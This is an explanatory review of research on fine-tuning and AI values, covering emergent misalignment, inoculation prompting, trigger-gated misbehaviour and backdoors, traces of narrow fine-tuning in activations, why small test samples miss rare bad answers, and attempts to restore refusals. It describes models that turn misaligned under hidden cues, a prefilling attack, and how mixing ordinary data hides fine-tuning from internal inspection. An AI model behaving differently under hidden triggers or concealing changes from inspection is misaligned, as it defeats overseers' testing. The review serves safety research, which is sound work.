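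Models also learn unintended cues in ordinary training. Developers assemble an assistant's training data from separate datasets for tasks such as coding, mathematics and refusals. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several odd habits of the open model Tülu 3 to differences between these datasets. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the model's training data, 85% of them in one coding dataset, and the model sometimes answers formally worded requests with unrequested code. About 250 examples correct false claims about who invented something, and the model learned to reject true claims in the same format, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accept true claims, made fewer false denials.

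Murray and colleagues found similar misplaced behaviour in commercial models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but couldn't trace it to the training data because that data isn't public. These behaviours aren't misaligned in the way that praising dictators is, but if 250 examples about inventors can accidentally create a cue, a small batch of bad examples in a large training set presumably can too.

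### Inoculation prompting

One method for preventing emergent misalignment adds a cue to the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every bad training example and left it out when they used the model. GPT-4.1 still learned to write insecure code, but it showed far less misalignment elsewhere. The method also works on harmless traits. After training on answers in capitalized Spanish with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model often answered in capitalized English.

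Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the bad examples less surprising to the model. If a model gives a bad answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 50% with it, the instruction lowers the loss on that answer from 6.6 bits to 1 bit. That leaves much less loss for training to reduce by changing the model's general character. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect, which supports this explanation.

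However, the model could also learn to behave badly when the instruction is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models with fixed prompts unrelated to the trait, and in some set-ups this suppressed the trait once they removed the prompt. Rephrasing an inoculation prompt in thousands of ways usually made it less effective. The results are noisy, with one training run per condition, and in one set-up irrelevant prompts made the traits generalize better. But we would expect some effect of this kind, because the weight difference responds to activity that the training examples share, including activity produced by a fixed prompt.

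Inoculated models probably learn less bad behaviour overall, and show some of what they do learn only when the instruction is present. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that instructions asking for the bad trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and that some of the protection remained when the instruction was present during testing. If inoculation only made bad behaviour conditional on the instruction, there would be no protection in that case.

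How much misalignment a model shows when the training instruction is present depends on where the training answers came from. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and everything else truthfully. One version used the model's own answers (on-policy training), and the other used answers from Qwen3-32B. When tested with the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. GPT-4.1 was already likely to produce its own answers under the instruction, so it had less to learn from them.

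On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. In another test, DeepSeek's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers came from a model that reasoned first and the data included that reasoning. It still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning from the data, so the reasoning text accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Reinforcement learning normally trains a model on its own answers, which may partly explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation removed 75% to 90% of the misalignment in their set-up.

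### Gates leak

Unexpected prompts often trigger the conditional behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an inoculation prompt that told it to be malicious and evil. The model later gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

Another of their experiments trained models on 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked their name in that format, models trained without inoculation answered Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated other models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so nearly 100% of the time when the system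 prompt contained that instruction. Inoculated models also claimed to be Hitler at a substantial rate when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

Some of these triggers are weaker evidence of leakage than they look. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced Hitler up to 90% of the time in some inoculated models, but it also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, confined the behaviour to close paraphrases of that prompt. How well inoculation confines the behaviour therefore seems to depend heavily on the prompt's wording and on chance differences between training runs.

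Similarity in the model's internal activity predicts which prompts trigger the new behaviour better than similarity in wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice with the evil-assistant instruction. The 7-billion-parameter models averaged 1.2% misaligned answers without a system prompt and 48.1% with the instruction. For a range of other prompts, the researchers measured how similar the model's activity just before answering was to its average activity on the training examples. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. In the 14-billion-parameter models, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51.

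The comparison may favour internal activity slightly, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation. They also didn't alter the activity to see whether the behaviour changed. But the result would help explain why the opposite of an instruction can also trigger the behaviour. An instruction and its negation mention the same things, so they may leave the model in similar states. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token as the cue, and models often still showed misaligned behaviour when the instruction containing it was negated.

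Behaviour that was acceptable in training can also spread to contexts where it isn't, when the model represents the two contexts similarly. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on examples in which selecting by sex is normal, such as animal breeding. The models' rate of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%, while their results on broader alignment tests changed little. The original models already represented the two kinds of question similarly, and fine-tuning shifted both representations in much the same way. In a parallel experiment on privacy, up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably fix the problem, but good examples from the affected subject did.

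Adding good examples under other prompts can also help confine a bad trait to the prompt deliberately tied to it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside a small number of examples without the bad trait, paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for it, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. All the other examples kept the inoculation prompt. The trait leaked less than with ordinary inoculation in all six set-ups, but leakage rose substantially when some of the supposedly clean examples contained the trait.

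A more drastic way to confine the behaviour is to tie it to a learned label that ordinary text can't reproduce. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested 1,040 typed prompts on one Qwen model, and none put the model in the same internal state as the label did. But on some tasks, typed descriptions of the bad behaviour still triggered it.

### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's internal activity in unrelated contexts without visibly changing its behaviour there. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran models from before and after narrow fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning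 topic. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments".

The researchers gave this information to an AI agent, which worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

We would expect these traces when the training data gives a model no reason to treat some inputs differently from others. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting towards baking on all inputs. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the direction of the shift with the original model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, so the shift had been helping them fit it. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary text, which the shift had made harder.

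Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly reduced the traces, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. Mixing in ordinary data, which can keep standard questions from revealing bad behaviour, can therefore also make the fine-tuning harder to detect from the model's internals. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace, so narrow fine-tuning is a poor model of how companies train their assistants.

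### What a clean test result means

In the earlier example of a gate that is almost closed, the model gave bad answers to 0.6% of ordinary chat prompts, and a test with 50 prompts would probably find none. Doubling the size of the test doesn't help much, because the probability that 100 independent answers include no bad one is still

(1 − 0.006)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

A tester would need to read about 500 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. A service that handles a million such conversations would produce about 6,000 bad answers.

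The right cue helps a tester find bad answers much more than a larger sample does, because no number of prompts without the cue can show how the model behaves with it. At the 22.3% rate that Dubiński and colleagues found with the code format, the probability of seeing no bad answer in 20 attempts is 0.777²⁰, or about 0.6%. But a tester who hasn't seen the training data may never think to ask for a Python string.

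The calculation also assumes that every prompt is equally likely to produce a bad answer. In one GPT-4o model that had received 10,000 good conversations, clear misalignment appeared on only two of the eight questions. The average rate of bad answers over many questions can therefore be low even when the rate is much higher on a few of them, and repeating the same safe question 500 times would not detect the problem.

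Automated searches can find some cues that people would miss. Murray and colleagues built a tool that combines features of prompts, such as formal language or a particular subject, and keeps trying those that lead to a specified kind of failure. It doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data. But someone still has to describe the failure to look for, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no cue triggers it.

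### Does conditional behaviour prove that the old values are intact?

Conditional misalignment shows that a model's old behaviour survives in ordinary contexts, but it doesn't show that the original mechanism still produces that behaviour. The model could have learned to imitate it during fine-tuning. In the experiments that mixed good and bad data, the good conversations trained the same behaviour that later seemed preserved. When the good data came after the bad, the model had already become broadly misaligned, so it may have partly relearned its good behaviour.

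Inoculation provides better evidence. In the insecure-code experiments, every training example was bad and included the inoculation instruction, yet the models mostly behaved well without that instruction. The examples couldn't have taught them to answer ordinary questions well, so they must have learned this in earlier training. Fine-tuning could still have damaged parts of the assistant's character that these questions don't test.

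Even if fine-tuning leaves the computations behind a value fully intact, the model might not have kept the value. If honesty is a disposition, a model that becomes deceptive when asked for a Python string is less honest than it was before, however well it behaves elsewhere. The original GPT-4o behaved well in that format too. But about three quarters of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers in the code format were still not misaligned, so the model may have kept some of its old disposition even there. Dubiński and colleagues measured only the models' answers. Activation patching between the original and fine-tuned models would help show whether the good answers still come from the same computations.

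## Can a lost trait be brought back, and what does its return prove?

If fine-tuning has only switched a trait off, a little more training should bring it back. In several experiments, ten examples or even one were enough to restore refusals. But a model can also learn a simple behaviour quickly from scratch, so fast recovery is weak evidence that the trait survived unless it is compared with a relearning control, a model that never had the trait and receives the same training.

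A value such as honesty usually has several parts, including admitting mistakes, correcting false assumptions and not inventing sources. If researchers retrain only one of these and the others return too, the model may be drawing on something it already had.

### What each account predicts

| | Overwriting | Global suppression | Compartmentalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed compared with a relearning control** | About the same | Faster, unless the suppression is very strong | Faster in the fine-tuning context, with no retraining needed elsewhere |
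| **Recovery by prompt alone** | None | Little, with ordinary prompts | Yes, with a prompt unlike the fine-tuning data |
| **Facets not retrained** | Return only as far as they appear in the control | Return together | Return together |
| **Contexts not retrained** | Trait appears only as far as it does in the control | Trait returns in most of them | Trait never left most of them, but may stay missing in the fine-tuning context |
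| **Fine-tuned behaviour afterwards** | Fades as the trait replaces it | Weakens, but is easy to bring back | Persists when its cue is present |

A control model that never had the trait is needed when testing whether the trait returns in other facets and contexts, as well as how fast it returns. A model that had never been honest might start correcting false assumptions after training on admitting mistakes, just because the two go together in human writing. It also matters when the models are compared, because the control can catch up by the end of training, as it did in the experiment on plot twists.

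### Ten refusals, or one

Guo and colleagues broke refusal by fine-tuning on harmless data, then tried to restore it. When Llama and Qwen had been fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the harmful-answer rate back to 0% in both. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

The repair restored refusals but little general knowledge. The Llama model with 256 added safety examples had lost more than half its MMLU score after training on the 5,000 harmless examples, and the repair raised that score only from 30.6% to 32.7%. The harmless training may have suppressed refusal but damaged knowledge more deeply. It may also be that the repair's 50 examples were enough to teach refusal from scratch but far too few to teach the knowledge that MMLU tests.

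Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, needed only one example. They fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful questions and answers, then trained each for ten passes on a single request, "How can I bypass system security checks?", paired with a short refusal. An algorithm had chosen this example from 256 candidates. GPT-4.1 received ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many. These are the harmful-answer rates:

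| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The repair barely weakened other skills. A Llama model fine-tuned on database queries mixed with harmful examples scored 97.3% on the queries before the repair and 97.1% after it.

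Refusals also returned for kinds of harm that the example didn't mention. In one experiment, the researchers repaired Llama 2 7B Chat with a refusal from a single category. A refusal about privacy lowered the harmful-answer rate from 95.2% to 1.2%. The test covers 11 categories of equal size, so restoring refusals only for privacy would have lowered the rate to about 87%. A refusal about malware was the least effective, but it still lowered the rate to 16.4%.

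Zhang, He and colleagues found that the repair also worked across contexts in models with a backdoor. In Llama, the harmful-answer rate was 92.7% with the trigger and 12.4% without it. Training on one refusal without the trigger reduced both rates to zero. If a gate had kept the harmful behaviour separate, we would expect much of it to survive when the trigger was present. By contrast, a little misalignment remained in GPT-4o's code format even after training on 10,000 good conversations.

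A globally suppressed trait should return across categories and contexts, but a model that had only learned to refuse anything suspicious would give the same results.

### Did the models recover refusal or relearn it?

Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the power of a single example to its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights. When they split the gradient for each weight matrix using singular value decomposition, the strongest 20 components accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared size in four models. The gradient from one general refusal also overlapped strongly with the average gradient from all the safety examples (0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap), so one refusal pushes the weights in much the same direction as hundreds would.

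This explains why one example can replace many, but the explanation would apply equally well to a model learning to refuse for the first time. Refusals are short and formulaic, and models learn them about as easily as any other fixed sentence.

Zhang, He and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of training steps, t, needed to bring the loss on the safety example within ε of its minimum. Up to a constant,

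t ≤ r · (ℓ/μ) · log(starting excess loss / ε)

r measures how many directions matter, and ℓ and μ describe the shape of the loss. The model's history affects the bound mainly through the starting loss, and the bound grows only logarithmically with that loss. Suppose the target excess loss is 0.01, and a previously safe model starts at 2 while a model that never refused starts at 8. With the other quantities equal, the bound for the second model is only 26% higher. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that surviving refusals would make recovery much faster.

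Two details of the results suggest that the models learned something new. All three open models in the table ended up giving harmful answers less often than they originally did, whereas restoring the old trait exactly would have restored its failures. The wording of the refusals changed too. In the paper's one example, the original Llama model refused to help with a pipe bomb and explained the danger and the legal consequences. The repaired model gave a brief refusal that ended with "Please follow safety guidelines", almost a copy of the sentence in its single training example.

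Another result is easier to explain if the model's tendency to refuse survived fine-tuning. The researchers tried an example in which a user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies, "I don't understand what you're asking for." It reduced Llama 3.1's harmful-answer rate from 95.5% to zero, although the reply doesn't mention harm or clearly refuse. The example may have reactivated that tendency. It may also have taught the model to deflect requests of any kind, and only a test on harmless requests could rule that out.

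Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) come closest to a relearning control in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They aligned models, reversed the alignment with further fine-tuning, and then aligned them again. The second alignment was faster than the first for refusing harmful requests, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of the models' writing. The first alignment serves as the control because the models had not yet had that training.

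Their theory suggests what the earlier alignment might leave behind. In its simplest form, the push towards aligned answers from one position in the training data is

driving force = Σ data(i) · [good(i) − bad(i)]

where the sum runs over possible next tokens i. Data(i) is the token's probability in the training data, good(i) is its probability in the model when the answer goes on to be aligned, and bad(i) is the same for misaligned answers.

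Suppose two models each refuse 1% of harmful requests, and every refusal in the training data begins with "Sorry". The model that was never aligned begins 10% of its refusals with "Sorry", while the previously aligned model begins 90% of its refusals that way. If neither ever begins a harmful answer with "Sorry", the driving force is 0.1 for the first model and 0.9 for the second. The training therefore pushes the previously aligned model nine times as hard, even though the two models are equally unsafe.

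Faster realignment shows that something survived, but what survived may be only a preference for a certain way of refusing. Earlier training had also included similar alignment data, which could make that data easier to learn again. Retraining with new examples in a different style would show whether more than the wording survived.

### Recovery without retraining

A prompt can't add anything to a model's weights, so restoring a lost trait with a prompt alone seems to avoid the problem of relearning. Guo and colleagues tried something similar by making fine-tuned Llama models begin every answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the model with about 10,000 added safety examples, this cut the rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. They argue that the phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so the representations needed for refusal must still exist.

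However, the phrase could produce refusals without any judgement of harm. In ordinary text, an apology at the start of a reply usually leads to a refusal, whatever the request was. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training changes a model's predictions most at the first few tokens of an answer and much less after that. An opening can therefore largely determine the rest of the answer. When they forced the first four tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to suit an attacker, 47.5% of attacks succeeded. An apologetic opening can presumably make an unsafe model refuse in the same way.

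The opening was much less effective in the model with only 256 safety examples, where the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. This suggests that practice at completing refusals matters, which makes some sense if the effect depends on learned phrasing. Guo and colleagues could have tested whether the models were using judgement by putting the same opening before answers to harmless requests. If the models had refused those just as often, the opening's effect would have been no evidence about whether they still recognized harm.

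### Retraining misaligned models

Formulaic wording is less of a problem for emergent misalignment, because the retraining data need not contain refusals. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They retrained it on either secure code or correct health advice, for 35 steps of four examples each. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice.

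The health advice contained nothing about crime or domination, yet after training on it the model largely stopped recommending them. This is a good example of parts of a trait returning without being retrained themselves. But the test counts only malicious or clearly harmful answers, and a model that had never been an assistant might also stop giving them after some training on sensible advice. Wang and colleagues did not test such a model as a control.

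Some of the old behaviour also survived. Training on health advice made the toxic persona feature less active but did not return it to its original level. The resulting model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. So the health data suppressed the broad misalignment but left more of the insecure coding in place, as compartmentalization predicts. On a wider set of questions, every kind of misaligned behaviour declined, but some had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

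In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had less success when they retrained models that had learned to answer harmful requests. The models often recovered only partly, and the retraining sometimes reduced their general abilities.

### The effect of answer length

Fast realignment may also be partly an artefact of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model realigned after about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned during the second round of risky training, so the safe examples at first seemed to have protected it from becoming misaligned again.

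Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they shortened the safe answers to match, the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again, so its apparent immunity to that training had clearly disappeared. They conclude that rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled. This seems stronger than their results support, because their plot for the matched data still shows misalignment falling soon after the safe training begins.

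Longer training answers give a model more tokens to learn from, and a model that has learned to write long answers may also add more warnings and qualifications. Either effect could make the model appear to have recovered its values when it had mostly changed its style.

This is the most serious challenge to the recovery results, although it comes mainly from one model and one subject. Other experiments have similar differences between their datasets. Health advice differs from insecure code in much more than correctness, and a refusal is usually far shorter than an answer to a harmful request. A good recovery experiment would use retraining data with the same length and format as the data that removed the trait, or at least show that changing them doesn't affect recovery.

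### Repairing the weights

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, recovered lost abilities without any training data. Their method applies singular value decomposition to each weight difference. It treats the few strong pieces as the new skill and the many weak ones as noise left over from training. For a square matrix, it deletes every piece weaker than about 2.86 times the median strength. The repaired weights are then

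W_repaired = W_old + strong pieces of ΔW

The researchers tested this on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on seven tasks. Where fine-tuning had lowered a score on another benchmark, the repair recovered 81% of the loss on average, while the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new tasks. The largest drop was in Qwen's school mathematics score, which fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. The repair recovered about 88% of that loss.

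Refusals mostly returned as well. These are the results for the models fine-tuned on Winogrande, a test of common sense, and WikiQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Each cell gives the rate in the original model, after fine-tuning and after the repair:

| Model and task | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0%, 75.5%, 84.0% | 8.0%, 3.6%, 5.6% |
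| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0%, 81.0%, 94.5% | 2.8%, 0.8%, 1.2% |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0%, 100.0%, 97.0% | 2.8%, 15.6%, 4.0% |

In the last row, Qwen refused every harmful request after fine-tuning on WikiQA, but it also refused far more safe ones. Measuring only refusals of harmful requests would have made this look like an improvement. The repair reversed both changes. In Llama, some of the original model's mistaken refusals came back along with the correct ones. We would expect this if the old trait itself returned, because a model's errors are part of how it behaves.

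But the method's formula starts from the original weights, so the repaired model could have got its refusals from the original model even if the fine-tuned model contained no trace of them. The results show that fine-tuning's damage is largely separable from the new skill, which is useful to a developer who has both versions, but they don't show that the trait survived in the fine-tuned model.

The two studies also, unexpectedly, found the damage in different places. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced forgetting by shrinking the strongest new directions, whereas Abro and Tahir reduced it by deleting the weakest changes. The training methods may explain the difference, since the first result came from LoRA and the second from full fine-tuning, which spreads an update over more directions.

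*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes another method that repairs a fine-tuned model in a few steps. It compares how well the original and restored versions of a Qwen model predict individual examples. By the third step, the correlation between their losses was 0.996 on harmful examples but only 0.460 on ordinary instructions. The high correlation suggests that the old safety behaviour was still easy to recover. However, some texts are harder than others for any model to predict, so two models could have correlated losses without sharing any safety training.

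### What the experiments left out

Few of these studies checked for both over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and relearning:

| Study | Method of recovery | Over-refusal | Relearning control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 10 or 50 safety examples, or a refusal opening | Not measured | None |
| Zhang, He and colleagues | One refusal | Noted only when a direct correction to the weights was too strong | None |
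| Wang and colleagues | Secure code or correct health advice | Not reported | None |
| Rao and colleagues | Safe financial advice | Not measured | None |
| Abro and Tahir | Filtering the weight difference | Measured | Not applicable, since there was no retraining |

General benchmarks don't measure over-refusal well. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by the probabilities a model gives the listed options, so a model can do well on them and still refuse when it has to write an answer. Zhang, He and colleagues included a test with open-ended questions, and their repaired Llama 2 model did as well on it as the original. This shows that the repaired model doesn't refuse everything, but it may still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

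In Guo and colleagues' results, the repair lowered scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 10.6 and 13.0 points in the two fully fine-tuned models with 10,000 added safety examples. Training on refusals may have made these models more inclined to answer "no". Other scores changed much less, so the cause could also be specific to BoolQ.

### A test that could separate the accounts

A better experiment would retrain one facet of a value and measure the others, both in a model that used to have the value and in one that never did. The fictional Charter for trading ships would suit this well. No model has learned it from ordinary text, and it contains several rules that can serve as facets. The experiment could go as follows:

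1. Train one copy of a model on documents about the Charter, and another on the same amount of similar text without it.
2. Fine-tune both copies on decisions that favour profit, until they follow every rule equally rarely in that format.
3. Retrain both on a single rule in a single format, using 1, 10 and then 100 examples. The answers should match the profit-seeking ones in length and style.
4. After each dose, measure how often the models follow the other rules in the retrained format, in the profit-seeking format and in very different ones, such as casual conversation or a long task with tools.
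5. Check whether the models apply the rules where they don't belong, and whether they repeat the original Charter model's mistakes.

The evidence for survival is the difference between the two models' improvements on rules that neither was retrained on:

survival effect = (gain in the Charter model) − (gain in the control)

Suppose both models follow the other rules 20% of the time before retraining. Afterwards, the Charter model follows them 70% of the time and the control 45%. The gains are 50 and 25 points, so only the 25-point difference between them is evidence that something survived. Without the control, we might attribute all 50 points to the old value.

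If fine-tuning overwrites values, the effect should be close to zero in every format. If it suppresses them globally, the effect should be positive in most formats. Under compartmentalization, even before retraining, the Charter model should follow the rules in formats unlike the profit-seeking data, while the control should not. The profit-seeking behaviour should also still appear in its original format after retraining in a different one.

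A positive effect would be more informative than a null result, because strong suppression can also slow relearning, as it did in Luo and colleagues' grammar model. Patching activations or removing the directions that fine-tuning added could help determine whether overwriting caused a failure to recover.

The test is harder to run on real values. Every large model's training data includes a great deal of text by honest and considerate people, so no model can serve as a perfect control for honesty. Researchers could use an earlier version of the same model, from before its assistant training, but this comparison would isolate only what the assistant training added.

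### Bad traits can come back too

If a good trait can survive the training that removes it, so can a bad one. Huang, Chen and Dong derive a second force, which they call the rebound force, that works in both directions. If S is the probability that an answer is aligned, its simplest form is

rebound force = (1 − S) · Σ bad(i)² − S · Σ good(i)²

The sums are larger when a model has only a few ways of giving that kind of answer. If both sums are 0.5, the force at S = 0.9 is −0.4, which pushes the model towards misalignment, and the force at S = 0.1 is +0.4, which pushes it back towards alignment. So further training can reverse a strongly aligned model as easily as a strongly misaligned one. A narrow set of stock refusals also makes the aligned model less stable.

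Removing good behaviour doesn't take much data. Zhang, Li and colleagues made Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 substantially less safe with LoRA and just 13 harmful examples, one for each category of harm. But when they alternated between harmful and safe training, both kinds of training became less effective with each round. This is hard to reconcile with the faster realignment that Huang, Chen and Dong found. The repeated training may have damaged the models more generally, since their other abilities also declined.

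If the quick return of refusals shows that refusal survived harmful training, then the quick return of misalignment shows that misalignment survived the repair. Both inferences need a control. A developer could train the repaired model and a model that was never misaligned on the same few bad examples, then compare how quickly they change. If the repaired model becomes misaligned much faster, the repair probably only suppressed the problem.
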